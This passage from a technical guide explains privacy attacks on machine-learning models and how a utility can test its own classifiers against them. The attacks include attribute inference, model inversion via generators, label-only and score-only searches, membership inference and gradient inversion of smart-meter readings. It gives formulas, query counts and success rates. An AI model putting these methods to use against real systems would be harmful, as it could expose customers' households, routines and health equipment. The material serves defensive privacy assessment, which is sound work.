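The objection is weaker for small datasets and overfitted models. In the 2015 decision-tree study, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 trees on random halves of each survey and found that being in the training half raised the attack's precision by as much as 70% and its recall by as much as 20%. They also report a 593-fold improvement in precision on the steak survey, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

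The steak survey probably produced such a large gap because the tree had memorised much of it. Mehnaz and colleagues trained a tree on almost the same respondents, and it gave the right steak preference for 96% of them. Demographic details and a few habits are unlikely to predict steak preference that accurately, and a neural network trained on the same data was right for only 34%. For 75 of the 331 respondents, only one age group produced the correct steak preference, and the label-only attack guessed the age group correctly for 96% of them. The most common age group covered only 28% of respondents. An energy company could have a similar problem with a class that contains only a few dozen confirmed cases.

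Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, argue that comparisons with imputation understate the risk because they average over everyone, and an attack that does badly overall may do very well on a few groups. To find out what makes a group vulnerable, they built 19 versions of each of two training sets, varying how strongly the hidden attribute was correlated with the class. Their attacks generally became more successful as the correlation grew stronger, and the same was true among men and women separately.

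An attacker can look for such groups without auxiliary data by submitting the same records with different values of the hidden attribute and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. A large average change within a group suggests that its attribute and class are strongly linked, so the attacker can concentrate on that group. In the medical-equipment example, the change from 0.10 to 0.80 would be a strong signal.

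In these experiments, imputation fell behind when the correlation was strong, partly because of how the comparison was set up. Kabir and colleagues gave the imputation attacker one auxiliary dataset with the original correlation, while the training sets had stronger correlations. An attacker with accurate auxiliary data would do better. But a real attacker may well have data from a different region or year, so an assessor should test that case too.

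### Running the test on a utility's classifier

The customer-support classifier is better to test first than the tampering detector. Mehnaz and colleagues consider attribute inference unrealistic when a model has very many inputs, because each one has little effect on the output. One field in a short account record can change a score much more than one missing half-hourly reading out of 48.

The assessor needs two sets of people: members, whose records were in the training data, and non-members, whose records were not. Both sets should come from the same population and period, or a change in tariffs or customers could look like a leak. All records from one household must go into the same set. These conditions are easiest to meet by setting aside non-members at random before training. For a classifier already in use, the records the developers kept back for testing may serve as the non-members.

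The test can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the hidden attribute and an attacker from the exposure inventory. Write down which fields the attacker knows, whether they know the customer's true class, and what the classifier returns to them.
2. Build the baseline guess by training an imputation model on auxiliary records that belong to neither set. Give it everything the attacker knows, including the true class. Repeat with different amounts of auxiliary data, such as 50, 500 and 5,000 records, and with data from a different region.
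3. Run the attack on members and non-members, using the same auxiliary data and the same rule for deciding whom to name. Fix the rule on separate records first.
4. Subtract the baseline guess from the attack's result for each set. Then compare the two differences.
5. Repeat the calculation for each subgroup, with a separate baseline guess for each.

 

The subtraction in step 4 isolates what *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls the "incremental signal".

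The following figures, invented to show how to read the result, are the share of correct names on a list of customers likely to have medical equipment.

| | Baseline guess | Attack | Added by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30% | 46% | 16 points |
| Non-members | 30% | 42% | 12 points |

The classifier helps the attacker by 12 points even with people it was not trained on, so it reveals a pattern that the attacker's own data did not show. The other 4 points may be a leak from members' records. But with 100 names on each list, the standard error of the gap between the two attack results is about 7 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 names on each, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Retraining the classifier on several different random splits, as the warfarin researchers did, is a further check.

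Accuracy is a poor measure for rare attributes, as the 95% in the medical-equipment example shows. Precision and recall are more informative if the assessor reports them with the length of the list. For a numerical attribute, such as household income, the assessor can measure how narrow a range the attacker can establish. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses such a measure to test a defence against a label-only attack.

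Subgroup results need particular care. Mehnaz and colleagues report that their label-only attack guessed marital status correctly for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. This gap doesn't by itself show that women are at greater risk, because if 85% of the women in the data were single, guessing "single" for all of them would have done almost as well. The assessor should choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because among dozens of small groups a few will look vulnerable by chance. Obvious choices are age bands, regions, tariffs and the classifier's own classes. In the census test against a decision tree, the label-only attack found 99.8% of the married people among high earners and 0.3% among low earners.

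The test is still needed after the sensitive field is removed from the classifier. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an attack by Duddu and Boutet that trains a second model to infer a sensitive attribute from a classifier's explanations. The attack worked even when the attribute was absent from the training data, and even when the attacker used the explanations without the predictions. If the support classifier no longer takes medical equipment as an input, the assessor cannot try "yes" and "no" in that field, but can still train a model to predict the attribute from the scores and explanations. The baseline guess should use the same customers and known fields, but not the scores or explanations.

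### Harm without a leaked record

Some researchers regard learning about a population as ordinary science, not a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans accept this where the pattern is already public, since an attacker could make the same inference without the model. But an energy company may be the only organisation that knows how medical equipment relates to payment history, tariff and priority support across a million homes. If its classifier reveals that relationship, outsiders can make better guesses about individual customers, including people who joined after the company trained it.

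A thief looking for homes with valuable medical equipment has no reason to care whether the classifier memorised a customer's record or learned a general pattern. Wrong guesses can do harm too. In the worked example, 950 of the 1,350 people on the attacker's list have no such equipment, but a thief or fraudster might target them anyway.

The company's choice of remedy depends on whether the classifier leaks individual records or reveals a general pattern. If it leaks records, leaving a customer's record out of the training data can protect that customer. This gives almost no protection against a general pattern, because the classifier can learn the same pattern from other people's records. In that case, the company has to restrict who can use the classifier or reduce what its answers disclose.

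## Testing whether training records can be reconstructed

The attribute-inference test involves trying every possible value of a missing field, which works when the field has few possible values. A whole load curve has far too many, so an attacker who lacks one has to search for it, using the classifier's outputs to choose what to try next.

Most published searches of this kind target face recognition. An assessor who commissions a test on a utility's classifier must adapt them and needs to know which results depend on the targets being faces.

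### Raising a score step by step

In the face-recognition part of their 2015 study, Fredrikson and colleagues trained three classifiers on photographs of 40 people, with seven photographs and one class for each person. The attacker had the model and a person's name, but no photographs. The attack starts from a blank image and tries to reduce a cost:

c(x) = 1 − f̃ₙ(x)

Here x is the current image and f̃ₙ(x) is the model's score for the person named n. At each step, the attack calculates the gradient of the cost, ∇c(x), which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

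new x = x − 0.1 × ∇c(x)

The attack takes up to 5,000 steps, and stops early if the cost has not improved for 100.

To test the reconstructions, the researchers showed each one to paid online workers beside five photographs and asked which photograph, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest classifier, which scores an image using weighted sums of its pixels, the workers answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six possible answers. The attack on this classifier took 1.4 seconds per face.

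The other two classifiers were neural networks with hidden layers. They recognised faces more accurately, but their reconstructions were worse, with one giving faint outlines and the other a blur. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, explain why deep networks are hard to invert this way. The effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves. Nothing keeps the search among images that look like faces either, because the classifier has only learned to tell its 40 people apart, and many meaningless pixel patterns can score highly.

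An unrestricted search on the tampering detector could go wrong in the same way. It might return a curve that alternates between zero and the maximum every half-hour and scores 0.99, although no home uses electricity like that. Such a curve could help someone trying to fool the detector, but it would reveal almost nothing about customers.

The 2015 attack also works with scores alone, by changing each pixel in turn to estimate the gradient. This takes about two queries per pixel, or 20,600 per step for images of 10,304 pixels. The simplest model needed about six steps, or some 115,000 queries. The deeper models needed thousands of steps, and Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing one face would take 50 to 80 days. A load curve has only 48 readings, so each step would take about 96 queries and a 100-step search fewer than 10,000, though the search can still return unrealistic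 curves.

### Searching only among realistic inputs

Zhang and colleagues avoided unrealistic images by restricting the search. The attacker first trains a generator, a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic input. The training data are public, such as face photographs from the internet, and need not include the target. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real photographs from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

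The attacker then searches over the generator's list of numbers, z, instead of over individual pixels:

z* = argmin [λ × L_id(z) + L_prior(z)]

The terms are:

- **G(z)** is the input that the generator produces from z. The finished reconstruction is G(z*).
- **L_id(z) = −log C(G(z))** is the identity loss, where C is the classifier's score for the chosen class. The loss is 4.6 when the score is 0.01 and 0.1 when it is 0.9.
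- **L_prior(z) = −D(G(z))** is the prior loss, where D is the discriminator's rating of how realistic the input looks.
- **λ** sets the balance between the two losses. Zhang and colleagues used 100.
- **argmin** means the value of z that gives the lowest total.

The search needs both losses because it could drift back towards strange images that score well if it used only the identity loss, and would find a realistic face belonging to nobody in particular if it used only the prior loss.

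Zhang and colleagues had white-box access and used public and private data with no people in common. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. They report identification accuracy about 75% better than the 2015 method's against a face recogniser.

They also proved that the more a model relies on a sensitive feature to predict a class, the more closely an attacker with good public data can estimate how that feature is distributed within the class. If tampered load curves share a distinctive shape, a good detector has to learn that shape, and an attack can then expose it. Other research links inversion to overfitting, which makes a model predict less well on new data. The two findings are compatible because overfitting leaks individual records, while predictive power reveals the general pattern of a class.

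Later attacks use better generators and choose their starting points more carefully. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe one called PPA, which generates many random faces and keeps those with the highest scores for the target person. It improves these using an objective like the one above. Finally, it randomly alters each result and keeps those whose altered versions still score highly, which helps remove images whose scores depend on a few exact pixel values. Against an undefended deep network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people, PPA's attack accuracy was 85.93%. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation model assigns to the intended person.

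### When the attacker sees only scores

PPA needs the model's gradients, so it requires white-box access. Attackers who receive only scores can search with the same generators, but for years they needed a huge number of queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, present a cheaper attack called SMILE:

1. Generate 2,500 random faces, submit them to the target and record the scores.
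2. Download a face recogniser that somebody else trained on different people, and retrain its last layers to reproduce those scores. This is the surrogate model.
3. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate, which costs no queries.
4. Use the result as the starting point for a search on the real target, with 1,000 queries for each person.

The table compares SMILE's query counts with those of two earlier score-only attacks. One uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes to z raise the score. The other, Mirror, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far.

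| Attack | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 800,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Mirror | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1,100,000 |
| SMILE | 3,500 | 12,500 | 52,500 |

Li and colleagues say SMILE needs about 5% as many queries as earlier attacks. The table supports this, with SMILE using 4.8% as many queries as Mirror for 50 people and a lower percentage in every other comparison. At $0.001 per query, a price they quote for commercial face recognition, attacking one person would cost $3.50 instead of $80 or more.

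The evidence that SMILE also succeeds more often is weaker. Li and colleagues attacked a model trained on 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, targeting 49 of them. With the better of two generators, SMILE's attack accuracy was 69% or 74%, depending on the surrogate, compared with 63% for reinforcement learning and 45% for Mirror. SMILE's lead over reinforcement learning is only three to five faces out of 49, which could be chance. Across all the targets, SMILE's accuracy ranged from about 38% to 90%.

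SMILE depends on the attacker finding a suitable model to retrain. For load curves, the equivalent would be a model that distinguishes between other households, which a firm could train on its own clients' curves. The firm could also send 3,500 queries through a supplier interface in a day or two.

### When the attacker sees only labels

Even without scores, an attacker can see when a change to an input is large enough to switch its predicted class, and a label-only attack can use these label changes to guide its search.

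BREP-MI, the attack in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla et al., 2022), starts from a generated face that the classifier already gives the target label. It tests many points at the same distance from the face's latent vector, z, in different directions. If the points on one side get a different label, the edge of the class is close on that side, so the attack moves z the other way. Once every point gets the target label, it increases the distance and repeats the process. This gradually moves the face from the edge of the class towards its centre, where Kahla et al. expect it to resemble the training images more closely.

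*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared BREP-MI with the score-only reinforcement-learning attack on undefended networks of the same design, using three kinds of biometric image. The reinforcement-learning attack had up to 10,000 search episodes per person, each using at least one query. BREP-MI had 100,000 queries per person, plus those it used to find a starting point. A reconstruction counted as a success only if both the target and a separate evaluation model assigned it to the right person.

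| Data | People | Success with scores | Success with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 530 | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Palm prints | 50 | 54.0% | 20.0% |
| Irises | 150 | 90.7% | 66.0% |

Removing the scores made palm prints much harder to recover but made little difference for faces, where the label-only attack had the larger budget. Liu and Zhu suggest that palm prints may be difficult because the generator has to reproduce each person's pattern of lines. Results for one kind of data therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even with the same attack and a similar model.

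Other label-only attacks use the target's labels to train new models. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) trains surrogate models, then runs a white-box attack on them. It reports results more than 15% better than the previous best label-only attack on every benchmark. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) uses the target to label a public dataset, then trains a diffusion model on that dataset. The diffusion model turns random noise into an image for any label the attacker requests, without a further search. When Liu and Zhu tried this method on palm prints, it recovered few identities.

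#### Finding a starting point

A search like BREP-MI's cannot begin until the attacker has an input with the right label. This is a serious obstacle when there are thousands of classes. In the 8,631-person model, Li and colleagues found that 84% to 88% of the people had no match among 2,500 generated faces, and more than half had none even among 40,000.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular person's face can target the people who received the most matches. Li and colleagues did this using only labels and a surrogate model, and reached attack accuracies of 16% to 39% with 2,500 generated faces. An average over all classes would hide the risk to these people, so a test should report results for each class.

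Utilities' classifiers usually have only a few classes, so an attacker can easily find inputs to start from. If the tampering detector flags one in a hundred generated curves, 2,500 queries will yield about 25 starting points.

### Recovering the input behind an observed score

The attacks so far look for an input that is typical of a class. An attacker who has seen the scores for one customer's record wants that particular record, and can train a second model, called an inverse model, to map scores back to inputs. In the version that *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) describes, the attacker generates the training inputs. The inverse model, I, learns to recover each input x from the target's confidence vector, T(x). A common way to train such a model is to minimise the total squared error:

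Σ ‖I(T(x)) − x‖²

The attacker needs one query for each example used to train the inverse model, but can then apply the model to any number of victims without further queries.

The method's main weakness is that when many inputs produce the same scores, their average minimises the squared error in the formula. If the tampering detector gives a household 0.98, the inverse model will return something close to the average of all the training curves that scored 0.98. The result may look plausible, but one score is not enough to identify which of those curves belongs to the household.

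Values from inside the network are far more revealing. Liu and Zhu reconstructed individual face photographs from two layers of an undefended network and measured their structural similarity to the originals, with identical images scoring 1. Reconstructions from the earlier layer scored 0.957, and those from the later layer 0.622. A utility could face this risk if a drone ran the first few layers of the photograph classifier and sent the results to a server to finish the classification. Anyone who intercepted those results might recover most of the photograph. The exposure inventory should therefore include such connections, even if no user sees the values.

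Label-only versions of inverse models also exist. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) estimates the missing confidence vector from the target's labels and error rate, then reconstructs the input from that estimate. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* simply chooses a random example of the class from the attacker's own generated data. That example may disclose something sensitive, such as what a rare disease looks like in a scan. But almost all of its detail comes from the generator, so the example is weak evidence that the classifier has leaked anything.

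### How researchers score success

The target model's score is poor evidence that a reconstruction is accurate, because the attack was designed to raise that score. In one of Liu and Zhu's tests, on a compressed version of the palm-print model, the target assigned 94% of BREP-MI's results to the intended person, but the separate evaluation model did so for only 20%.

Attack accuracy avoids this problem by relying on the separate model. Researchers usually train that model on the same private data and for the same task as the target, though often with a different design. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue that the two models are still too similar. They rescored 27 attack set-ups using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model that can compare images. They gave Gemini each reconstructed face with four real photographs and asked whether the reconstruction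 showed the same person as the photographs.

PPA's attack accuracy against one network trained on FaceScrub fell from 91.39% under the standard method to 28.37% under Gemini. The table shows approximate results for 1,000 reconstructions, calculated from the paper's rates.

| | Gemini: same person | Gemini: different person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluator: success | 268 | 645 | 913 |
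| Standard evaluator: failure | 16 | 71 | 87 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Gemini judged 645 of the 913 successes (about 71%) to be false. The paper reports a "false positive rate" of 90% for this attack because it divides by a different total, the 716 reconstructions that Gemini judged to be failures, of which the standard evaluator passed 645.

Ho and colleagues attribute these false matches to inputs that score highly for a class without resembling it. Models trained on the same data for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so when the target misclassifies an image, the evaluator often does too. As a check, they gave the evaluators ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired at random with one of the people in FaceScrub. The evaluators matched fewer than 1% of these photographs to the paired person, compared with between 74% and 89% of the reconstructions that had failed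 to show the right face. Li and colleagues noticed the same effect in the reinforcement-learning attack, where the evaluation model gave high scores to some badly distorted faces.

Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The standard evaluator passed 44% of the images that people rejected. Gemini passed 15% or 23% of them, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The human judgements support the main criticism, but suggest that the problem may be smaller than the 90% figure implies.

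The size of the correction also varies between attacks. For BREP-MI against a model trained on CelebA, another face dataset, accuracy fell only from 80.94% to 72.91%. The correction can reverse a comparison. PPA scored 12 points lower against one network design than against another under the standard evaluator, but 2 points higher under Gemini. Published tests of defences have the same weakness.

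Attack accuracy measures whether a reconstruction belongs to the right class, not whether it matches anyone's record. It also includes successes that come from what the generator had already learned rather than from the model under attack. A company testing its own model has the private records, so it can measure how close each reconstruction comes to them and compare the result with the baseline guess.

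### What changes when the classes are not people

In face experiments, each class is assumed to contain one person. Ho and colleagues also tested a dog breed classifier, and Gemini classified 75% of the reconstructions as the right breed. That success rate is high, but matching the breed does not reveal anything private about a particular dog. Zhang, Jia and colleagues likewise attacked a chest X-ray classifier, whose classes are diseases rather than patients.

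Inverting a class that combines several patterns may not produce a realistic example. Suppose half the tampering cases in the training data involve bypassing the meter overnight and the other half in the evening. The detector may give its highest score to a curve with both gaps, which matches neither group.

The attacks also depend on the attacker having a good generator. In one comparison by Ho and colleagues, an attack on FaceScrub used a generator trained on varied photographs from Flickr or one trained on painted portraits. By Gemini's assessment, 34.46% of the reconstructions succeeded with the photographs and 1.56% with the paintings. The standard evaluator's figures were 95.85% and 72.50%, so relying on it would have hidden how badly the second attack failed.

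The next table applies both assumptions to the four example classifiers. The entries are reasoned estimates, not experimental results.

| Classifier | What a class contains | Data for a generator | Likely result of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter-tampering detector | Thousands of homes in "normal", perhaps a few dozen in "suspected tampering" | Published load curves, but few from tampered meters | A typical suspicious curve |
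| Customer-support classifier | Many customers in each class | Account records from another company | A typical priority customer |
| Network fault or intrusion detector | Possibly a handful of incidents in "suspected intrusion", all at one site | Simulations, or data held by an equipment vendor | Readings resembling a real incident |
| Equipment-photograph classifier | Pictures from many sites in each class | Public photographs of similar equipment | A typical worn part, perhaps with a familiar background |

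The tampering detector's small "suspected tampering" class needs more care than its "normal" class. If most of the small class's curves came from three homes, a typical curve for that class could closely resemble a curve from one of those homes. However, the attacker's generator may be poor at this class because public data consist mostly of ordinary households.

Reconstruction is a less suitable test for the customer-support classifier, and attribute inference is the more serious threat. Many of the classifier's fields are categories, such as tariff or age band, which a search cannot adjust in small steps. Reconstructing a typical priority customer would also reveal little beyond the company's published eligibility rules.

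The intrusion detector may be the most exposed of the four. Serious incidents are rare, so a company's training examples for that class might all come from two or three events at the same substation. A reconstruction could reveal details of those events. The main obstacle is finding a good generative model, because operators publish little data of this kind. An equipment vendor or a former contractor might have enough data to train one.

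The photograph classifier is closest to those in the published experiments, and attackers can find plenty of public images to train an image generator. Its classes describe the condition of equipment, so a reconstruction should show a generic worn part. If most of the "urgent repair" pictures came from one site, the reconstruction could also show a fence or building there, because the model might learn the background as a sign of the class.

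All these judgements change if the company trains a model with one class per site or household, such as one that recognises which pumping station produced a flow curve. The face-recognition results then apply much more directly.

### Commissioning the test

The company can run the attack on an offline copy of its classifier, so the test does not disturb the live service. If outside testers should not see customer data, the company can give them a replica with the same design and training method, but trained on published load curves. The testers can then check every reconstruction against those curves. The replica should also have the same number of homes in each class as the original, because larger classes in the replica would make the original look safer than it is.

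White-box access is the best place to start because it needs no live queries and usually gives the strongest attack. In Li and colleagues' test on VGGFace2, the white-box attack PPA reached 98%, while the black-box attack SMILE reached at most 74%. The testers can then repeat the test for each route in the exposure inventory, using only the scores or labels available there and the number of queries a real user could send.

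The free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes *Model Inversion MIFace*, a ready-made version of the 2015 attack for classifiers that have continuous inputs and provide gradients. It would suit a neural network that takes load curves, but not a decision tree or a model whose inputs are mostly categories. It does not include a generator, so if it returns only unrealistic curves, the company should still commission an attack that uses one.

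The generator must be trained on records from homes or sites that are not in the classifier's training data. Otherwise, a convincing reconstruction might come from records the generator memorised rather than from information in the classifier's outputs. Testing two generators, one trained on local data and one on data from another region, shows how much the attack depends on the data the attacker already has.

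The testers should fix the number of reconstructions per class in advance and report all of them, including failures. Liu and Zhu did this by keeping one final result for each person. An engineer who does not know which curves are real can judge whether the reconstructions are plausible, but checking their accuracy requires comparing them with the private records.

For a class that covers many homes, the testers can measure how far each reconstruction is from the nearest training curve and from the nearest curve of similar homes left out of training. Both sets of curves must be the same size, because a larger set will usually contain a closer match by chance. As in the attribute-inference test, a consistently better result for the training homes suggests a leak from their records.

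When a class covers one site, the test should compare training days with held-out days from that same site. Suppose a water company has a classifier that recognises 40 pumping stations from their daily flow. Without querying it, the attacker's best guess is the average curve for all stations, which has an average error of 30%. The reconstructions have an average error of 12% for training days and 13% for held-out days. These results would give little sign that the model memorised particular days, but they would show that an attacker can learn each station's routine from it. Grouping the stations into broader classes might hide that routine.

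## What has been recovered from meter readings and other utility data

The harm from recovering a load curve depends on what people can work out from it, whereas a recovered face is obviously sensitive.

### What a load curve reveals

Load curves can reveal details of the home itself, as well as occupancy and daily routines. Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues, in *Inferring the Hidden*, list earlier studies that inferred which appliances people use, the type of home, whether the residents own it, and whether it has a sauna or swimming pool.

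Non-intrusive load monitoring uses a household's total consumption to work out which appliances are running. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) treats it as a privacy attack and proposes using a home battery to add misleading appliance patterns to the total. Half-hourly readings limit this inference. A 3 kW kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.15 kWh, and so does a 300 W appliance that runs for the whole half-hour, so one reading cannot distinguish them.

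Even half-hourly meter readings reveal a good deal about the people in a home. Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues (2023), in *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy*, predicted eight characteristics of 4,233 Irish households from readings covering 536 days on average. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a home with the characteristic gets a higher score than a home without it, which is 50% for guessing. The AUC was 86% for living alone and 83% for having children, but only 67% for the type of house.

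A curve can also identify its household. Some companies share readings under random codes and change the codes often so that nobody can follow one home for long. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust* (Cretu, 2024) matched weekly electricity and gas records to the right household 73.4% of the time among 5,139 households, and 54.5% of the time with electricity alone. Guessing would succeed about 0.02% of the time. Someone who holds other readings from the same home may therefore be able to trace a reconstructed curve that has no name attached.

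All these inferences use real readings, often covering much more than a day. A typical curve for a class, or a blurred average, would support few of them. An assessor can find out how much a reconstruction reveals by running the same occupancy or appliance test on the reconstructed and real curves and comparing the results.

### Reconstructing readings from training updates

The most accurate reconstructions of meter readings come from gradient inversion attacks on federated learning. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that forecast electricity use. In their set-up, each household's meter trains the model on its own readings and sends a central server a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error. The server follows the training protocol but tries to recover the readings. It has access to the model's design, its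 current parameters and the number of examples each gradient covers.

The attack works as follows:

1. Make up a day of readings and the day after it, which the model would have to forecast.
2. Calculate the gradient that the model would produce from these two days.
3. Adjust the made-up readings to bring this gradient closer to the household's real one.
4. Repeat for 5,000 steps.

The quantity to minimise is:

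‖∇W̃ − ∇W‖₁ + R

∇W is the household's gradient and ∇W̃ is the gradient from the made-up readings. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across all parameters. R penalises readings that stray far from a straight-line trend, fail to repeat in a regular cycle, or fall outside a plausible range. The attacker trains a second network on auxiliary data to predict that range from the gradient.

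When a gradient comes from a single example, the attacker can calculate the second day's readings exactly. Suppose the model's last step is a forecast ŷ = wx + b, and training minimises the squared error (ŷ − y)², where y is the household's real reading. The gradient then includes these two numbers:

- for b: 2(ŷ − y)
- for w: 2(ŷ − y) × x

Suppose a model forecasts a meter reading y as ŷ = wx + b, and the gradients of its squared error are 0.2 with respect to b and 0.6 with respect to w. Dividing the second by the first gives the input, x = 3. The server knows w and b, say 0.5 and 0.1, so it can calculate that the forecast ŷ was 1.6. Since 2(1.6 − y) = 0.2, the real reading was 1.5. Meijer and colleagues extend this calculation to a full day of readings.

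The attack was tested on four datasets, including half-hourly readings from London homes. The table gives the London results for gradients computed from a single example. The error measure runs from 0 to 2, and recovering a reading of 0.50 as 0.61 would give an error of about 0.20.

| Type of network | First day, best earlier attack | First day, TS-Inverse | Second day, best earlier attack | Second day, TS-Inverse |
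|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |
| Convolutional | 0.027 | Under 0.0001 | 0.006 | Under 0.0001 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.743 | 0.194 | 1.079 | 0.106 |

Even the older attacks recovered readings almost perfectly from the simplest network. The temporal convolutional network was harder to attack, partly because it randomly switches off some of its units during training.

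Averaging each gradient over several examples also makes the attack harder. With four examples per gradient, the lowest errors on the London data for the temporal convolutional network were about 0.47 for the first day and 0.25 for the second. Meijer and colleagues report no results for more than four, although training often averages over dozens. The attack recovered the general trend but not the detail from networks built entirely from gated recurrent units, which discard some information as they read through a series.

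Adding random noise to the gradients gave less protection than it first seemed to. On another electricity dataset, noise raised TS-Inverse's error for the first day from almost zero to 0.59. But an older attack that learns to map gradients to readings had an error of 0.22 after training on noisy gradients. A company testing such a defence should include an attack trained against it.

This access differs greatly from querying a deployed classifier. A household's gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model, all computed from that household's readings. A score from the tampering detector can reveal only what the finished model has retained, and even someone with the model file can calculate gradients only for inputs they already have. TS-Inverse therefore applies to a company that trains a model across customers' meters or jointly with other suppliers, but its error figures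 do not apply to queries sent to a finished classifier.

### Querying models that fill gaps or make forecasts

Other researchers have attacked trained models by querying them, which is closer to the tampering detector's situation. However, those models return readings instead of classes, so each answer can reveal more.

#### Finding peaks in missing readings

In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) attacked models that fill in missing meter readings. Two of the three researchers work at the French energy company EDF. They trained the models on half-hourly readings from London households, with one month per household. The attacker has a customer's readings for that month except for a 12-hour gap. The attacker submits them to the model and looks for peaks in the readings it fills in. A peak counts as correct if it is within an hour of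 a real one.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same attack on identical models trained on data from other households. The table gives the recall and precision for the inferred peaks.

| Model | Recall, trained on the household | Recall, trained on others | Precision, trained on the household | Precision, trained on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 87% | 48% | 75% | 40% |
| SAITS | 90% | 55% | 78% | 43% |
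| iTransformer | 92% | 57% | 80% | 45% |

The models trained on other households could find some peaks from common daily patterns. The gap of at least 35 points suggests that the target models had memorised details of individual homes. But the gap probably overstates the risk to an average customer, because the test covered only households that the membership attack had already detected. That attack selects curves that the target model fills in unusually well, which would widen the gap.

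#### Detecting who was in the training data

The membership attack compares the target model's error on a curve with that of a similar model trained on public data. If the target's error is much lower, the curve was probably in its training data. For the three models in the table, the AUC was 65% to 71% when the company trained the model from scratch. It was 85% to 90% when the company trained a public model further on private data, because the attacker could use the original public model for comparison. An assessor should therefore record whether a classifier began as a public model.

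*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) reports membership tests on forecasting models trained on electricity loads and, separately, on brain recordings. The attacker could query the finished model and knew its design and training method. Attacks that combined many records from one person or customer often achieved perfect detection. The risk was greater when the training data covered fewer people and when the model forecast further ahead.

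These results support testing membership by household instead of by daily curve. If a company trains the tampering detector on nearly all its customers, learning that a household was in the training data reveals little. Learning that it was among the "suspected tampering" examples would be much more damaging, but neither study tested whether an attacker could determine a record's class.

#### Inferring household characteristics

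Aly and colleagues attacked forecasting models that each covered a single household. Companies can use such models to spot unusual consumption or faulty appliances. The attacker sends random readings, receives a forecast, and sends the forecast back as the next query. After enough repetitions, the output depends heavily on the patterns the model has learned. The attacker does the same with models trained on households whose characteristics are known, and trains a classifier to predict those characteristics from the outputs.

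The attacker had data from 80% of the Irish households, and the researchers tested the attack on the rest. The table compares the attack's AUC with that of predictions made directly from the readings.

| Characteristic | From the readings | From queries to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 86% | 81% |
| Main earner retired | 84% | 74% |
| Has children | 83% | 77% |
| Has a games console | 80% | 74% |
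| Cooks with electricity | 76% | 68% |
| Age of house | 71% | 64% |
| Has a desktop computer | 69% | 68% |
| Type of house | 67% | 64% |
| Average | 77% | 71% |

On average, the queries retained about 79% of the readings' advantage over guessing. According to the paper, the queries reveal about as much as the data itself, with a difference as low as 1%. That is accurate for desktop computers, but the readings also predicted those poorly.

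The attack does not reconstruct a load curve, and it depends on each model being trained on a single household. The tampering detector is trained on data from thousands of homes, so a similar attack could at most reveal facts about the whole group. The result matters more for a company that trains a separate model for each customer, which may need to protect each model as carefully as the customer's readings.

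### Matching households to averaged readings

Energy companies can also average the readings of similar households before sharing them, which is called micro-aggregation. Radovanovic and colleagues tested how well this hides individual homes. They took half-hourly readings for 2013 from 1,000 London households and divided the households into equal-sized groups. The attacker had each household's readings, labelled with a code, and each group's average, and tried to work out which group each household belonged to.

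The attack compared each week of a household's readings with the weekly averages of all the groups. It used the groups with the closest averages to choose a match for each week, then took the most frequent match over 51 weeks as its final answer.

With five homes in each group, there were 200 groups, so guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The best attack did more than 80 times better, placing over 40% of households in the correct group. With ten homes in each group, guessing would be right 1% of the time, and the best attack did less than 30 times better, placing under 30% correctly. Forecasting models trained on the group averages lost little accuracy as the groups grew. The best model's average error rose from about 0.110 kWh with groups of five to 0.124 kWh with groups of 200.

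The test favoured the attacker because both datasets covered the same homes and dates. It targeted released data and did not query a model, so it was not model inversion.

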